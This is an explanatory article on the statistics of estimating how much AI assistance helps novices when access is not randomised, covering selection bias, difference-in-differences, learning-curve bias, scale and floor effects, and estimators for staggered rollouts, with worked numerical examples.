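# Estimating how much AI assistance helps novices when access is not randomised

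## What uplift means and why access is often not randomised

In AI research, uplift is the change that AI assistance causes in a person's performance, compared with how the same person would perform without it. Employers want to measure it in programmers and customer-support agents, and schools want to measure it in pupils. Governments want to measure it because an assistant that helps a beginner with ordinary technical work may also help a beginner attack a computer network or do dangerous laboratory work. Much of the interest is therefore in novices, people with little or no experience of the task.

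The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the assistant. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies, 15 of which were randomised trials. But most people who now work with AI got access in other ways, such as being picked by a manager, getting a licence when one became available, or signing up themselves. A quasi-experiment estimates a causal effect from differences in access that the researcher did not randomise.

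Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because the word suggests improvement, and some studies find that AI access does not improve performance. Organisations also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK government's AI institute uses it with bad actors and harmful tasks in mind, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between one model version and the next. The simplest approach is to let uplift be positive, zero or negative, so that an assistant that makes people worse at a task has negative uplift.

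### Two outcomes for every person

Statisticians define uplift exactly using two potential outcomes for each person. Y(1) is their performance if they have the assistant, and Y(0) is their performance if they do not. The person's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody can observe both. A trainee who attempts a task with the assistant on Tuesday cannot also attempt it unaided on Tuesday, and by Wednesday she has Tuesday's practice behind her. Researchers therefore work with averages, and they have to say whose average they mean. Let Z = 1 stand for a person who has access, Z = 0 for a person who does not, and E for an average. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) separates the average effect over everyone, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], from the average effect on those who gained access:

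E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1]

Quasi-experiments usually try to estimate the second quantity, because a rollout gives direct evidence only about the people it reached. The two quantities can differ a good deal. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, randomised AI access among 1,174 adults in Argentina who were solving a business problem. Access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among the less educated and by 0.83 among the more educated. A firm that gave such an assistant only to its less educated staff would see the larger effect, and would overestimate the benefit to its other staff if it assumed the same effect for them.

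### Points and ratios

Uplift can be measured as the difference between success rates with and without assistance, or as their ratio. If assistance raises a group's success rate from 5% to 10%, the difference is five percentage points and the ratio is 2. If it raises another group's rate from 50% to 55%, the difference is again five points, but the ratio is only 1.1. The difference gives the number of extra successes per hundred attempts, while the ratio depends heavily on how rare success was without assistance.

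Studies of dangerous capabilities often report ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists earlier results, including a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks and gains of 2.53-fold and 1.70-fold with two Anthropic models. Readers also need the unaided success rate, because a 4.16-fold gain could mean a rise from 5% to about 21% or from 20% to about 83%. When nobody succeeds unaided, which is common on hard tasks, the ratio is undefined.

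### Having the assistant and using it

People who receive an assistant may not use it. The access effect, which trial statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the effect of receiving the assistant, whether or not people use it. The use effect is the effect of using it.

Receiving access to an AI tool can have a much smaller effect than using it regularly. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 office workers, half of whom were randomly given a licence for Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant inside email and document software. Receiving a licence cut time on email by 1.3 hours a week. For workers who became regular users because they received a licence (using Copilot in at least half the weeks), the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week.

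Dividing the effect of access by the difference in usage rates gives the effect of use. If access raises average success by 6 points, and 60% of the people with access use the tool while nobody without access does, then the effect of use is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points among the users. The lottery serves as an instrument, meaning that it shifts use but affects performance in no other way. The result depends on that condition holding. The calculation also attributes the whole gain to the people who count as users, so a strict definition of use can inflate the answer. Dillon and colleagues' estimate for regular users, for example, may include hours that occasional users saved.

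Which effect matters depends on the decision. A firm considering licences for all its staff should care about the access effect, which includes staff who don't use their licences. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) points out that the use effect matters more to organisations that train their staff well or plan to take back unused licences. The use effect is probably also closer to what a security analyst wants to know about a determined person who would certainly use the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the access effect as the main analysis and the use effect as a check on it. This seems right because the access effect needs fewer assumptions.

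Access to AI can also come as part of a larger programme, whose other parts contribute to the measured effect. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly chosen grades did online mathematics exercises with an AI tutor available. Nearly all the students with access (96%) tried the tutor, but the median student sent it no messages on two out of three practice days. Assignment to the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and a full year of active participation raised them by an estimated 0.14. The 0.14 is the effect of taking part in a programme that consisted mostly of exercises, not the effect of using AI. Oreopoulos and Low note that the same exercises without the tutor produce similar gains.

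### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Comparing people who have the assistant with people who do not can overstate how much it helps, because the two groups may already differ in ability or motivation. Suppose trainees who use an assistant complete a task 60% of the time, and trainees who do not use it complete it 40% of the time. If the users were keener and better prepared, and would have reached 50% unaided, then the assistant added only 10 of the 20 points between the groups. The other 10 came from the difference in motivation and preparation.

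The general formula comes from adding and subtracting one term, the unaided performance of the people who had access:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0] )

The left side of the equation is the observed gap between the two groups. The first term on the right is the effect of access on those who gained it, and the bracketed term is selection bias, the difference there would have been between the groups if neither had the assistant. In the example, 60 − 40 = (60 − 50) + (50 − 40).

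Selection can also hide an effect. For example, managers might give the assistant to struggling trainees who would score 30% without it and 40% with it. If non-users also score 40%, comparing the two groups shows no gap, even though the true uplift is 10 percentage points.

Nobody observes the users' unaided rate, which is 50% in the first example and 30% in the second. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 20-point gap. Without some further assumption, the unaided rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the effect on users could be anything from a gain of 60 points to a loss of 40. One common assumption is that selection disappears among people with similar records, such as the same test scores and previous courses. This assumption is less convincing because records don't capture motivation or how much spare time a trainee had.

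Real data show the same pattern. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer-support agents at a large software company. Agents who never received the AI assistant resolved 1.7 chats an hour, and agents who had it resolved 2.5. But the second group were already resolving 2.0 an hour before they got the assistant, so 0.3 of the 0.8 gap predates it. The remaining 0.5 may not all be due to the AI, because the agents were also gaining experience.

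### What a lottery guarantees

Random assignment makes access independent of both potential outcomes. The people who win the lottery would, on average, have done as well unaided as the people who lose it, so the bracket in the formula is zero and the simple gap between the groups equals the causal effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference*, which credits the statistician Donald Rubin with first putting the argument in these terms in 1978, stresses that this independence is a much stronger guarantee than balance on the characteristics a researcher records. Random assignment also balances motivation and spare time on average. Any single draw can still favour one group by luck, which the margin of error allows for.

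*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised study of uplift. Between September 2025 and January 2026, a RAND team set cybersecurity challenges to 157 people of differing skill and randomly gave half of them access to AI tools. The estimates of uplift in completing a whole challenge from start to finish were mostly not statistically significant. If participants had chosen whether to use AI, the weaker ones might have used it more, hiding a real benefit. Random assignment rules out that explanation, but with 157 people spread over several levels of skill, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

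A lottery cannot make people use the tool or prevent contamination, where people in the comparison group use some other AI. The resulting estimate is for the models available at the time.

### Why there is often no lottery

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of support agents illustrates how access comes about in practice. Each agent had to attend a three-hour online training session before getting the assistant. Only two employees of the AI supplier ran these sessions, and both had other full-time duties. The software company had also capped its budget, so training stopped once the number of agents reached the limit in the contract. After that, newcomers could get access only when someone with a licence left. Managers chose who attended each session and tried not to send a whole team at once because customers would have had to wait. The share of active agents with the assistant on an average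 team rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021.

If anything, scarcity of this kind makes a lottery easier to justify, since somebody has to go without. In the Copilot study, each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the firms agreed to allocate at least 50 of them at random. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in early 2024 in which Alibaba randomised an AI assistant among 5,940 customer-service agents with less than a year in the job. But a firm has to care enough about measuring the tool's effect to let chance decide who gets access instead of its managers, and most rollouts go ahead without anyone asking what the effect is.

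In other settings, nobody controls access to AI, which makes it hard to randomise. Anyone can open a chatbot and start using it when they choose. Timing can vary even when an employer requires AI use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where a mandate in June 2025 pushed software developers towards AI tools, but they adopted them at different dates. Randomising access becomes even harder once people depend on these tools, and some developers now refuse to work without AI even for the length of a study.

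Trials are also slow and expensive. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said it was hard to recruit specialists, whose time is expensive, and one had settled for law students instead of practising lawyers. A rigorous study of a long task can take months or years from design to completion, and testing a new model requires recruiting new participants. RAND's cyber trial was soon out of date. Within a month of its publication, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that newer AI agents could solve the same challenges with little human guidance. Hazardous laboratory work adds the cost of supervised bench space, although researchers have run a 153-person trial in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological or chemical materials.

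### The variation that researchers use instead

Without random assignment, a researcher looks for differences in access that have little to do with how well people would have performed anyway. The most promising source is often a staggered rollout, in which different people or sites get a tool on different dates. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought researchers were neglecting staggered rollouts, since companies can rarely supply everyone at once and so create these differences at no extra cost. Researchers can then compare people who have the tool with those still waiting for it. This comparison works best when server capacity or geography sets the order, and badly when a manager gives the best or worst trainees access first.

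Cases where people chose to adopt AI are easier to find, but they give less reliable estimates of its effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* compares each developer's monthly output of code changes before and after they first used AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among developers whose AI use did not change. This removes any fixed difference between fast and slow developers, but a developer may have started using AI because they had just been assigned a large project, in which case their output might have risen anyway.

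Researchers can also use outside events that change access to AI regardless of personal choice. Cruces and colleagues cite research by Kreitmeir and Raschky on Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which took access away from people who had not chosen to lose it. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the dates on which firms' contracts with the software platform GitHub came up for review. It compares firms with earlier and later reviews to see how the timing affected first the adoption of GitHub's coding assistant and then employment. Employment is not a measure of uplift, but the same approach could be used to study performance if the review date is a good instrument. If a review also brought a firm new training or other new software, the estimate would wrongly include the effects of those changes in the assistant's effect on performance.

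## Difference-in-differences when people are still learning

When one group has gained access to an assistant and another is still waiting, researchers usually estimate uplift with difference-in-differences. They take the change in outcomes for the group that gained access and subtract the change over the same period for the group still waiting. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the 1840s and describe it as the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences.

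Suppose trainees at one site complete a task 40% of the time in March, get an AI assistant in April, and complete the task 60% of the time in May. At a second site, nobody gets the assistant, and success rises from 30% to 40% over the same period. Comparing the two sites in May suggests an uplift of 20 points, but the first site was already 10 points ahead in March. Comparing the first site's results in March and May also suggests 20 points, but trainees at the second site improved by 10 points without the assistant. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second site's improvement from the first's, which gives (60 − 40) − (40 − 30) = 10 points.

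### The estimator and its assumptions

Call March period 1 and May period 2, and let Z = 1 for people who gain access between the two. Y₁(1) and Y₂(1) are a person's performance in each period if they gain access in between, and Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are their performance if they do not. As before, the aim is to estimate the average effect on those who gained access:

E[Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | Z = 1]

The first site's results in May give the average of Y₂(1). The researcher needs two assumptions to infer the average of Y₂(0) for the same trainees.

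The first assumption is no anticipation, which means that future access does not affect current performance. Formally, Y₁(1) = Y₁(0) for everyone who later gains access. The assumption would fail if trainees heard in February that an assistant was coming and put off practising. Their March scores would be too low, and the estimate of uplift too high. If the announcement changed behaviour, Baker and colleagues suggest dating the start of access from it.

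It can also be hard to tell when access began. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not, dating adoption by the first Cursor settings file in each adopting project. Developers may have tried Cursor before adding that file, so the study excluded the month before adoption from its check for earlier differences between the groups.

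The second assumption is parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount had neither gained access:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | Z = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | Z = 0]

Together, the two assumptions give the missing average. Start from the first group's result before access and add the other group's change:

E[Y₂(0) | Z = 1] = E[Y₁ | Z = 1] + ( E[Y₂ | Z = 0] − E[Y₁ | Z = 0] )

At the first site this is 40 + (40 − 30) = 50%. Subtracting it from the observed average, E[Y₂ | Z = 1], gives the estimator:

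( E[Y₂ | Z = 1] − E[Y₁ | Z = 1] ) − ( E[Y₂ | Z = 0] − E[Y₁ | Z = 0] )

The calculation needs only four averages. If there are two groups and two periods, and the same people appear in both periods, a two-way fixed effects regression gives the same number. This regression has one constant for each person, one for each period and a single coefficient for access.

Before access begins, neither group has the assistant, so the gap between them measures selection bias. The parallel trends assumption is that this bias stays the same size afterwards. Data cannot confirm this, because the later bias depends on how the group with access would have performed without the assistant.

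The four averages also depend on how the data are weighted. Baker and colleagues illustrate this by comparing US states that expanded Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, in 2014 with states that did not. When every county is weighted equally, deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 9.3 in the states that expanded and 9.1 in the others, so the estimated effect is close to zero. When counties are weighted by population, the increases were 3.7 and 6.3, so the estimate is 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000. Researchers studying a rollout across training sites of unequal size face the same choice between estimating the effect at the average site and the effect on the average trainee.

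### What the subtraction removes

Difference-in-differences removes any difference between the groups that stays constant. If one site has more able trainees or better equipment, that advantage cancels out as long as it adds the same number of points in both periods. The method also removes shocks that affect both groups equally. If instructors everywhere switch to an easier version of the task in April and both groups' scores rise by the same amount, that rise cancels out too.

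Difference-in-differences does not remove anything that changes by different amounts in the two groups. If the first site hires a better instructor in the month the assistant arrives, the estimate includes the instructor's effect. Weaker trainees might also drop out of one site faster than the other. Even a shared event can bias the estimate if it affects the groups unequally. For example, a new manual might help beginners more than people who already know the work.

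Learning is a change of this kind, and it is usually large for novices. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* calls the general problem a selection-maturation threat. The groups are developing at different rates, so a difference between them at the end may have nothing to do with the programme. This can happen even when everyone learns in the same way, if some people started earlier.

### An effect of ten points from an assistant that does nothing

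Suppose all trainees follow the same learning curve, succeeding 10% of the time in their first week, 30% in their second, 45% in their third and 55% in their fourth. Group A starts one week before group B. Group A then receives an AI assistant that has no effect, and a researcher measures both groups once before and once after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% (week 2 of experience) | 55% (week 4) | +25 points |
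| Group B | 10% (week 1 of experience) | 45% (week 3) | +35 points |

The estimate is 25 − 35 = −10 points, so the assistant appears to make trainees worse. If group B receives the same useless assistant instead, the estimate is 35 − 25 = +10 points. Both estimates are calculated from the true success rates, so the error is not due to chance.

The size of the error depends on how much the curve bends. Writing f(s) for the success rate in week s of experience, the estimate when group A gains access is

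[f(4) − f(2)] − [f(3) − f(1)] = [f(4) − f(3)] − [f(2) − f(1)] = 10 − 20 = −10

The error is the gain from the third week to the fourth minus the gain from the first to the second. If trainees improved by the same amount every week, the two gains would be equal and the error would be zero. The error is also small for experienced staff whose performance has levelled off, because their two gains are about equal. Novices are harder to study this way because they improve fast at first and then slow down, so the two gains differ.

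The direction of the error depends on who gets access first. If a manager gives the assistant to the more experienced trainees first, the estimate will tend to understate a real benefit. With a true uplift of 10 points, the estimate for group A would be zero. If the newest trainees get it first, the estimate will tend to exaggerate the benefit or show one where none exists.

The same problem arises whenever groups are at different points on a curved path. *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic* (2021) describes it for Covid-19, where places that had their first cases on different dates would later have had different numbers of new cases even without any change in policy. The sign of the bias can again depend on the dates of the first cases and of the policy.

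Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, works out the algebra for surveys that interview the same people repeatedly, where being interviewed changes how people answer later. The same algebra can be applied to trainees by replacing number of interviews with weeks of practice. Okubo models the average outcome as the sum of an effect of the date, an effect of when the person started and an effect of experience. Two-way fixed effects then remove any linear effect of experience but leave its curvature as bias. If all the trainees started together, they have the same experience on any given date, so a shared learning curve causes no bias, whatever its shape. This is a strong reason to compare trainees within one intake where possible.

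### Comparing people at equal experience

If the groups started at different times, the researcher can correct for this by comparing them at the same point in their training. The four measurements in the table do not allow this comparison because each comes from a different week of experience. If group A gained access, the researcher also needs group B's results from one calendar week later than group A's, when group B is in its second and fourth weeks. Group B then goes from 30% to 55%, a change of 25 points. This gives the correct estimate, 25 − 25 = 0.

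This works only if group B still lacks the assistant in that extra week, which may not be the case in a fast rollout. If group B has gained access by then, the researcher can use group A's earlier results, from its first and third weeks, which may already be in the training records.

The remedy assumes that both groups gain the same number of points between the same weeks of experience, although one group can be better by a constant amount. Later intakes often violate this assumption, because instructors get better at teaching the course and recruiters may change the entry requirements. If group B were a faster intake that went from 35% in its second week to 65% in its fourth, the comparison at equal experience would give 25 − 30 = −5 points, even though AI again had no effect.

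Comparing the groups at equal experience also means comparing them on different dates, which brings back the shared shocks that the original method removed. If an easier version of the task arrives in the last calendar week and adds 8 points, it raises group B's fourth-week score but not group A's, and the estimate falls to −8.

With several intakes, a researcher can adjust for experience and date together by adding a constant for each week of experience to the constants for each person and date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer-support agents controls for time in the job this way. Okubo shows that the adjusted regression gives the right answer on average if the effects are additive and access does not depend entirely on experience. Because experience is the date minus the start date, a steady gain of five points a week could come from practice or from gradual improvements in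 the course. This ambiguity affects only the straight-line part of the trend, which the regression removes either way.

The adjustment fails when a programme gives every trainee the assistant at the same stage, say at the start of week 3, because there are then no aided and unaided trainees with equal experience to compare. Okubo shows that software may still print a coefficient for access, but its value depends on an arbitrary choice about which variable the software drops. Under such a schedule, the bend in the learning curve can also create apparent differences before access begins, even if nobody anticipated it. Okubo's simulations with three intakes show that the correction can be imprecise when there are only a few.

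Weeks since starting are a safer measure of experience than the number of attempts at the task, because the assistant cannot change how long ago a trainee started. Counting attempts may seem more accurate, but an assistant that saves time may let trainees attempt more tasks. Holding the number of attempts fixed would then remove part of the benefit from the estimate.

### Percentage points or ratios

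Whether parallel trends holds also depends on the scale. If one group's unaided success rate rises from 5% to 10% and another's rises from 40% to 45%, both gain five points, so parallel trends holds in percentage points. It fails in ratios, because the first group's rate doubles while the second's is multiplied by 1.125.

Suppose the first group had a useless assistant. A researcher working in percentage points would correctly find no effect, but one working in ratios would divide 2 by 1.125 and report that access multiplied the success rate by 1.78. If the second group had the assistant instead, the ratio would be 0.56, as if access had nearly halved the success rate. In a study of dangerous capabilities, the choice between percentage points and ratios could determine whether the study reports an alarming effect or no effect.

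Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, ask when a researcher can ignore the choice of scale. They consider every rescaling that keeps outcomes in the same order, such as replacing minutes with the logarithm of minutes. Parallel trends holds for all of them exactly when the whole distribution of unaided outcomes shifts in the same way in both groups. If F₁ and F₂ are the shares of people who would score y or less unaided in periods 1 and 2, the condition for every y is

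F₂(y | Z = 1) − F₁(y | Z = 1) = F₂(y | Z = 0) − F₁(y | Z = 0)

Roth and Sant'Anna show that parallel trends can hold on every scale for measuring performance, such as raw scores and their logarithms, in essentially three situations. Access may be as good as random, unaided performance may not change over time in either group, or the population may be a mixture of the two. The first two are unlikely here because access was not randomised and novices improve without help. The mixture would need some trainees whose access was effectively random and others who would not have improved without help, which is hard to believe of a real intake.

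The theorem concerns rescaling each person's outcome, which matters for scores and completion times. Roth and Sant'Anna point out that rescaling a pass-or-fail outcome only changes its two labels, so parallel trends still holds if it held before. The problem in the example of 5% and 40% arises later, when the researcher converts the group's average success rate into a ratio.

Data can sometimes show that the scale matters. Roth and Sant'Anna tested their condition on US wages between 2007 and 2015, comparing states that raised their minimum wage with states that did not. The condition implied a negative number of workers earning roughly $5 to $7 an hour, so a researcher using those data would have to defend a particular scale. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a small sample may not reveal the problem.

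In practice, researchers often choose a scale for other reasons. He and colleagues took logarithms of all their outcomes to deal with skewed data and make effects easier to compare. Their estimate that Cursor increased the lines of code added by about 29% therefore assumes that, without Cursor, lines added would have grown by the same percentage in adopting and non-adopting projects. A test did not detect earlier divergence between the two groups on that scale, which gives the assumption some support, but skewness is no reason to expect equal percentage growth. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that it is often not obvious why parallel trends should hold on the chosen scale.

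### Floors and ceilings

Success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and this alone can make parallel trends impossible. Ahn and Kasahara (2026), in *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity*, give an example about employment that also applies to trainees who can or cannot do a task. At the start, 50% of the group that will gain access can do the task, compared with 25% of the other group. Nobody who can do it loses the ability. In the group without access, two-thirds of those who could not do the task learn it, raising the group's success rate from 25% to 75%.

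Parallel trends then assumes that the first group would also have gained 50 points unaided, reaching 100%. If 87.5% of that group can do the task at the end, difference-in-differences gives an effect of −12.5 points. It is more plausible that two-thirds of those who could not yet do the task would have learned it in this group too, taking it to 83.3% unaided. The estimated effect is then +4.2 points, so whether the assistant appears to help or harm depends on the assumption.

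Floors cause similar errors. Ahn and Kasahara reanalysed a study of complaint rates after a 2012 reform of US financial regulation and found that assuming parallel trends implied complaint rates below zero. When they instead based the comparison on how often people moved between outcomes, the sign of the estimated effect reversed. On very hard tasks, a floor can also hide learning. Two groups may both score 0% for weeks while one is much closer to succeeding, so their past results look parallel even though that group will soon start to succeed without any help.

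A common response is to use a scale that keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, such as the logarithm of the odds (successes divided by failures). Ahn and Kasahara prove that this does not generally remove the bias when groups start from different rates. In the learning-curve example, it increases the bias. Group B's odds of success rise by a factor of about 7.4, from 10% to 45%. Applying that factor to group A's starting rate of 30% predicts an unaided rate of 76%, so the useless assistant appears to lower the success rate by 21 points instead of 10.

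Another option suits outcomes that are permanent once achieved, such as passing an exam. Deaner and Ku (2024), in *Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff*, point out that the shares of each group who have passed tend to converge as more people pass, even when the treatment does nothing. If 80% of one group and 60% of another have passed, the gap stays at 20 points only if those still trying in the first group pass at twice the rate of those in the second. At 90% and 70%, they must pass at three times the rate.

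Deaner and Ku therefore compare hazard rates, the rates at which people who have not yet passed do so. Suppose half of those remaining in each group pass in the next month. The share who have passed rises from 80% to 90% in the first group and from 60% to 80% in the second. Ordinary difference-in-differences estimates an effect of −10 points for the first group, but the hazard rates are equal, which correctly indicates no effect. To make this comparison, they replace each share p with −ln(1 − p), which rises by 0.69 in both groups.

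This also removes most of the error in the learning-curve example, if trainees who have succeeded once can always do so again. Of every 100 trainees in group B, 90 cannot do the task at the first measurement, and 35 of those 90 (39%) learn to do it by the second. Applying that rate to group A predicts that 57% would succeed unaided. The actual figure is 55%, so the error is about two points instead of ten. The error is this small only because the chance of a first success falls slowly along this particular curve. Comparing trainees with equal experience doesn't depend on the curve's shape, so it is better when the records allow it.

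Two measurements are enough for the hazard method only if both groups would have had the same hazard rate without the assistant. Deaner and Ku also allow one group's rate to be higher by a constant amount or a constant multiple, but estimating that difference takes at least two measurements before access begins.

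## Staggered rollouts and the estimators they require

In the examples so far, one group gained access and the other did not. In a staggered rollout, one site may get the assistant in April, another in June and a third in September, so each has its own before and after. Researchers have usually analysed such data with a two-way fixed effects regression covering everyone and every period:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βₜ + τDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

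Here Yᵢₜ is person i's performance in period t, αᵢ is a constant for each person, βₜ is a constant for each period, and εᵢₜ is noise. Dᵢₜ is 1 once the person has access and 0 before, so τ is supposed to be the effect of access.

With staggered access, this regression can give badly wrong estimates, even if parallel trends holds exactly and nobody anticipates the tool, because it has a single coefficient for access, as if the effect were the same for everyone and never changed. That is doubtful for novices, who may need weeks to learn how to use an assistant well.

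### What the regression compares

CRAN's *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time*, a guide to a package for the statistical language R, explains the problem. The regression compares people whose access is changing with people whose access is not. The comparison group sensibly includes people who never get the tool and people still waiting for it. But it also includes people who got the tool months ago, because their access isn't changing either.

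Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that τ is a weighted average of all possible two-group, two-period difference-in-differences estimates. Cohorts get more weight if they are larger or gain access near the middle of the study. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) points out that this decomposition is arithmetic and holds for any data, whether or not trends are parallel. Reading τ as a causal effect requires parallel trends and, as Goodman-Bacon shows, effects that stay constant over time.

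The second requirement arises because the regression compares late cohorts with people who already have the tool. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) calls these "forbidden comparisons". If the tool's effect on an early cohort is still growing, the regression treats that growth as a general improvement and subtracts it from the late cohort's gain.

### Three positive effects and an estimate of zero

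Suppose two cohorts of equal size are measured in three periods. The early cohort gets an assistant in period 2 and the late cohort in period 3. Nobody would improve without it, so every point in the table is an effect of the assistant.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cohort | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late cohort | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between periods 1 and 2, the early cohort gains access while the late cohort waits. This comparison is valid and gives (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, the true effect. Between periods 2 and 3, the late cohort gains access and the early cohort serves as its comparison group, which gives (1 − 0) − (3 − 1) = −1. The estimate is negative because the assistant raised the late cohort's score by one point while its effect on the early cohort grew by two.

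The regression weights the two comparisons equally and returns exactly 0. The true effects are 1, 3 and 1, which average 1.67.

Borusyak and colleagues derive the general formula for this layout. Writing E and L for the early and late cohorts, it is

τ = (effect on E in period 2) + ½ (effect on L in period 3) − ½ (effect on E in period 3)

or 1 + ½ − 1½ = 0. The better the assistant works for the early cohort in period 3, the lower the estimate.

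The minus sign comes from how the regression isolates the effect of access. It predicts each cohort's access from the person and period constants and uses only the gap between actual and predicted access. The early cohort has access in two-thirds of the periods, everyone has access in period 3, and the overall rate is one-half. Predicted access for the early cohort in period 3 is therefore 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6, above the actual value of 1. Because the gap is negative, a high score for the early cohort in that period lowers the estimated effect of access. Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, show that some weights must be negative if everyone gains access by the last period.

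When effects fade, the error goes the other way. If the early cohort scored 0, 3, 1 and the late cohort 0, 0, 3, the valid comparison would give 3 and the faulty one would give (3 − 0) − (1 − 3) = 5. The regression would return 4, which is larger than any of the true effects. The effects of AI tools can fade like this. He et al. found that software projects added three to five times as many lines of code in their first month with Cursor, but the gain disappeared after two months.

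Including people who never get access reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the original example had a third cohort of the same size that never gets the assistant and always scores 0. No effect would then have a negative weight, but the effect of 3 would have a weight of zero, so the regression would return 1 instead of the true average of 1.67. The faulty comparison would still get one-sixth of the total weight. Borusyak and colleagues show that, with complete records, negative weights disappear only if the never-access group has at least as many observations from before the rollout as there are observations of people still waiting for access after it begins.

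The weight on faulty comparisons is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) gives an example from US states in which these comparisons had 6% of the weight, yet no effect had a negative weight. It also notes that faulty comparisons create no negative weights if effects differ between cohorts but stay constant over time. The regression then gives a weighted average of the effects, although perhaps not the one the researcher wanted.

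### Group-time effects

Several newer estimators avoid the problem by never using people who already have the tool as a comparison group. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, begin by defining a separate effect for each cohort in each period. If G is the period in which a person first gains access, the group-time effect for cohort g in period t is

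ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0) | G = g]

To estimate it, let s = g − 1 be the last period before the cohort gains access. The researcher takes the cohort's change since then and subtracts the change over the same time among people who never get access:

E[Yₜ − Yₛ | G = g] − E[Yₜ − Yₛ | never]

If everyone eventually gets access, people still waiting in period t can serve as the comparison group.

In the original example, the effect on the early cohort in period 2 is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. The method can't estimate the two effects in period 3, because both cohorts have access by then. Getting one of the three effects right and leaving out the other two is still much better than reporting zero. Adding the cohort that never gets access makes it possible to estimate the period 3 effects. The early cohort's is (3 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 3, and the late cohort's is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1.

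The researcher then has to decide how to combine the estimates. Weighting all three equally gives 1.67. Averaging within each cohort first gives 2 for the early cohort and 1 for the late one, or 1.5 overall. Averaging by time since access gives 1 in the first period and 3 in the second, or 2 overall. Each is a legitimate average of the true effects, but they measure different things. A security analyst worried about a novice who has had time to learn the tool would probably care most about the second-period effect of 3.

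Callaway and Sant'Anna's method assumes parallel trends between each cohort and its comparison group from the last period before access onwards. It also assumes that outcomes do not change in anticipation of access, and that people keep the tool once they have it. The parallel trends can hold only among people with similar characteristics, such as the same entry-test score. The estimator then gives more weight to people in the comparison group who resemble the cohort, so the group must include such people.

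### The interaction-weighted event study

An event study estimates the effect for each period before and after access begins. It usually replaces the single access indicator in the regression with an indicator for each period relative to the start of access. This allows the effect to grow or fade over time, but the regression still assumes that it follows the same path in every cohort.

Suppose the late cohort in the example receives a better version of the assistant and scores 2 in period 3 instead of 1. The regression assumes that the first-period effect is 1 for both cohorts, so it treats the extra point as a general improvement. Subtracting that point from the early cohort's score of 3 gives an estimated second-period effect of 2, although the true effect is still 3.

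Abraham and Sun show that estimates for the periods before access can go wrong in the same way. They simulated 1,000 datasets in which the treatment had positive, growing effects and nobody anticipated it. The estimated effect one period before treatment was usually negative, which would have led a researcher to wrongly suspect a difference in trends.

They also found the problem in survey data on 2,813 older Americans who had been in hospital. In the ordinary event study, a hospital stay appeared to reduce out-of-pocket medical spending and increase earnings, although the estimates were not statistically significant. The corrected estimates had the opposite, more plausible signs.

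Their correction is the interaction-weighted estimator, often called Sun and Abraham after the order of names on the published version. It has three steps:

1. Run a regression with a separate effect for every combination of cohort and time since access.
2. Select the effects for one length of time since access, such as the second month.
3. Average them, weighting each cohort by its size.

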